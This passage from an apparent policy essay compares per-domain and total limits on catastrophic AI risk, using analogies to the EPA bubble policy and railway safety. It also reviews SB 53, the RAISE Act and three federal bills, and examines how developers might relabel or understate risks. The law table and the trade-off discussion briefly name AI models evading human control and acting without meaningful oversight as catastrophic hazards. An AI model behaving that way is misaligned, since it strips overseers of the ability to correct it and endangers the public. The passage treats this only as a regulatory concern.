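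The main dispute was about what counted as a reduction. Permits often allowed plants to emit more than they actually did. If a chimney was permitted to emit 100 tons a year but emitted only 60, the company could give up the unused 40 tons and emit 40 more tons somewhere else. Pollution would rise, although the permitted total stayed the same. Environmental groups also objected when companies claimed credit for shutting down equipment they would have shut down anyway. Under rules EPA tightened in 1986, companies generally had to count reductions from the lower of their actual and permitted emissions. In polluted areas without an approved plan for meeting the air quality standard, a bubble also had to cut emissions by at least another 20%.

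Some trades were unequal even when the emission reductions were real. At its steelworks in Middletown, Ohio, Armco controlled dust from roads and storage piles instead of adding equipment to its industrial processes. Road dust consists largely of coarse particles, which generally do less damage to the lungs than the fine particles that furnaces emit, so cutting a ton of road dust generally protects health less than cutting a ton of furnace particles.

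Environmentalists also challenged the idea in court. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a related rule that allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source when deciding whether new equipment needed a strict permit. The Court held that EPA had read an unclear law reasonably, but did not decide whether bubbles were good policy.

A company in a bubble could trade emissions only of the same pollutant, such as sulfur dioxide. Trading biological risk for cyber risk is closer to trading sulfur dioxide for lead, which EPA did not allow. Regulators could also check many emissions with instruments or from records of the fuel a plant burned. An AI regulator would be trading one expert judgment for another, so reductions that exist only on paper would probably be a much worse problem.

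### "Globally at least equivalent"

Railway engineers have a principle that permits trading risk between different kinds of hazard. A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in use, but the supplier may distribute the risk among hazards as it likes. The principle is called *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent", where "globally" means "overall". The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it in an older wording, "globally at least as good".

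A driverless metro shows why it is useful to trade risk between hazards. Without a driver watching the platform, passengers may be more likely to get caught in the doors, but there is also no driver who could run a red signal. If regulators required the new metro to be at least as safe as the old one on every hazard, they might have to reject it even though it would kill fewer people.

For AI, it is natural to compare a new model with the one it replaces. Suppose the old model has a yearly risk of 3 in a million from biology and 5 in a million from cyber, and the new model has 5 from biology and 2 from cyber. The new model passes because its total risk is 7 in a million instead of 8, even though its biological risk is two-thirds higher.

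The principle has two weaknesses here. It assumes that the existing system is acceptably safe. A railway can support that assumption with decades of accident records, but an AI developer has no such records. The principle also assumes that the new system replaces the old one. If customers keep using both models, the total risk is about 15 in a million, which neither comparison shows.

### Objections to trading

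The most serious practical objection is that a trade can depend on the least reliable estimate. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that raises its cyber risk by 5 in a million, and offers to offset this with new monitoring that it believes will cut its autonomy risk by the same amount. The cyber figure comes from a domain with a long record of attacks, but the autonomy figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the monitoring does nothing, the public bears the added cyber risk without any reduction in autonomy risk.

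A regulator could require the evidence for a risk reduction to be at least as good as the evidence for the increase it offsets, or require the reduction to be larger than the increase. American law takes the second approach for new factories in smoggy areas, which must arrange cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons for every ton they add, depending on how bad the smog is. These ratios would be far too small to cover the uncertainty about autonomy hazards. For now, it seems reasonable to let developers trade between domains with decent data and to bar them from using autonomy estimates to justify more risk elsewhere.

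Trading can also be unfair, because different people may bear the risks. People in crowded underground stations are most exposed to a chemical attack, while patients in intensive care are most exposed to a power cut. A developer that reduces the first risk doesn't compensate the patients for increasing the second. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the ethical principle of utility, since they concern general welfare more than individual liberties, but regulators can build fairness into them. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter thresholds for vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

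This objection is weaker for AI than for a factory. A pandemic threatens nearly everyone, and at the illustrative caps even a person in the most exposed group faces a small yearly risk. But the objection is still a good reason to cap each domain as well as the total, just as the FAA limits both the risk to each individual and the total risk from a rocket launch.

Some harms also have no equivalent that a developer could fairly trade them against. If the severity line is 1,000 deaths, a toxic gas release that kills 2,000 people counts the same as a permanent loss of human control over AI. A developer could raise the chance of losing control by 1 in a million, lower the chance of the gas release by 2 in a million, and report an improvement. Survivors of a gas release can prosecute the attackers and change the rules, but nobody could correct a permanent loss of control. A regulator can set a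 separate, much lower limit for irreversible events and forbid developers to offset those risks with reductions in others.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

Whether anyone can enforce a ban on such trades depends on what the law measures. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer.

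The table sets out three of the legal definitions. The FRONTIER column describes the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since revised the text. The RAISE column describes the New York bill as legislators passed it in June 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
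|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, and cyber weapons |
| Acts without meaningful human oversight | Cyberattacks and certain serious crimes | Certain serious crimes | Cyberattacks and certain serious crimes |
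| Evading human control | Listed | Not listed separately | Listed |
| Maximum probability | None | None | None |

All three list the routes to harm and apply the same severity threshold to each. None sets a cap for each hazard or a numerical limit on total risk. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

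SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If hackers direct a model step by step and shut down a hospital network, the attack falls outside the definition, however many patients die. The FRONTIER text would probably cover this attack, because it includes help with developing a cyber weapon, provided the help isn't publicly available.

The FRONTIER text also contains something close to an aggregate test, because it calls for enough safeguards to ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk across all the listed hazards, so an assessor has to consider them together. A developer could therefore offset higher biological risk with lower cyber risk, or either risk with larger benefits.

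Offsetting risk with benefits could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model speeds up medical research and saves 10,000 lives a year. Counting only expected deaths, that would outweigh a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people, which is an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. The British line for industrial accidents, extended to a million deaths, would allow a yearly chance of only 1 in 100 million. An assessor could give large disasters extra weight, but the definition doesn't require it.

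Like the overall judgment in the EU's code of practice, the test applies to one model at a time and leaves out the combined risk from several developers.

### Who can check each kind of limit

A specialist agency can check a per-domain limit with its own staff. Whoever checks an aggregate limit must see the evidence on every hazard, including classified intelligence about who might attempt an attack, and decide how to combine it. If the limit covers the whole industry, they also need confidential results from every developer. A company can't see its competitors' results, and a private auditor might lack access to the intelligence.

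Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The argument is even stronger for trades between domains, because a trade determines which people bear the remaining risk. A developer that pays for the safeguards shouldn't make that decision alone.

California's SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for what developers publish about their risk management, according to the State Assembly. It does require developers to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Officials can find out whether a company followed its published framework, but they can't enforce a limit that the framework doesn't contain.

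The federal bills would create stronger checks. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the bills divide the work differently.

| Bill | Who tests models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organizations | Orders against dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
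| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, which models must meet before internal or external use |

The FRONTIER text from July would let the regulator convene expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licenses for the verification organizations. That keeps some advantages of separate domains, but the organization that assesses a developer still has to judge the benefits and risks as a whole. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model after a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power suits emergencies, but a model that adds a small risk every year might never trigger it.

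MONITOR's licensing system would be a natural place for a total limit. The regulator could refuse to approve a new model that would take its developer, or the whole industry, over the limit. SAFE AI's binding standards could also include a total limit. In either case, the regulator would still have to decide what the limit should be.

SAFE AI would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit applies to every domain at once, including hazards nobody has listed, and a developer can't offset it by improving its filters. But it doesn't limit risk directly, so the risk it allows could be high or low.

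The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for US rules, warns that testing before release will restrain developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Government testing would have a further advantage under an aggregate limit, because the government's evaluators could compare results across all five developers.

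Congress may also allow several enforcers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Under a national total, states could then add stricter caps for hazards that worry them, such as attacks on their power grids. They could hardly set the national total themselves, because the same models serve every state and each state would want its own number.

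Most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The White House has moved sooner on one point, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Relabeling and low estimates

Every kind of limit gives a developer some reason to describe its risks favorably. Suppose a developer has a cap of 10 in a million in each domain, and its risks are 12 in biology, 6 in cyber and 5 in autonomy. It could comply by reducing its biological risk. It could also move a risk of 3 in a million, that hackers steal a model and use it to make a pathogen, from biology to cyber. Both domains would then be at 9, and the developer would pass unless the regulator counts such pathways in full in every domain they belong to.

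With a total limit of 20, the same developer would be over by 3, and moving a pathway from biology to cyber would leave the total at 23. The easiest way to get under the limit would be to lower an estimate, probably the one for autonomy, because nobody could prove that the right figure was 5 instead of 2. A total limit removes most of the incentive to relabel pathways, but gives developers a reason to understate the estimate that outsiders are least able to challenge. Relabeling would help only if the developer could move a pathway outside the limit's scope.

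The legal definitions create that opportunity. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that a human supervised a cyberattack, or that two attacks with 40 deaths each were separate incidents. Under the July FRONTIER text, it could argue that an attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. These arguments will sometimes be correct. A regulator can limit abuse by asking developers to report every serious scenario first, and to explain separately why they think any of them fall outside the law.

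The test that weighs benefits against risks also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits. A developer knows far more than its regulator about what a new model might do for medicine, and its marketing staff will already have written an optimistic description of those benefits.

A two-level limit weakens some of these incentives but doesn't remove any of them. A developer that relabels a biological risk as a cyber risk still has to fit it under the total limit, and one that understates its autonomy risk can't use all of the freed allowance for biology if biology has its own cap.

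Under the bubble policy, EPA stopped companies from claiming credit for cutting pollution they had never emitted. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to give developers credit for a reduction in risk that comes only from revising an estimate. A developer that installed a new safeguard could take more risk in another domain once outside testers found that the safeguard worked. If the developer had only decided that its old estimate was too high, an independent reviewer would have to agree first. Developers would complain, sometimes rightly, that this penalizes them for having been cautious at first. The regulator could respond by having independent reviewers check the first estimates too.

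Reviewers also need a reason to be frank. Under the July FRONTIER text, a verification organization loses its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It can keep the license if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. An assessor who suspects an autonomy estimate is too low therefore has a strong incentive to say so in writing.
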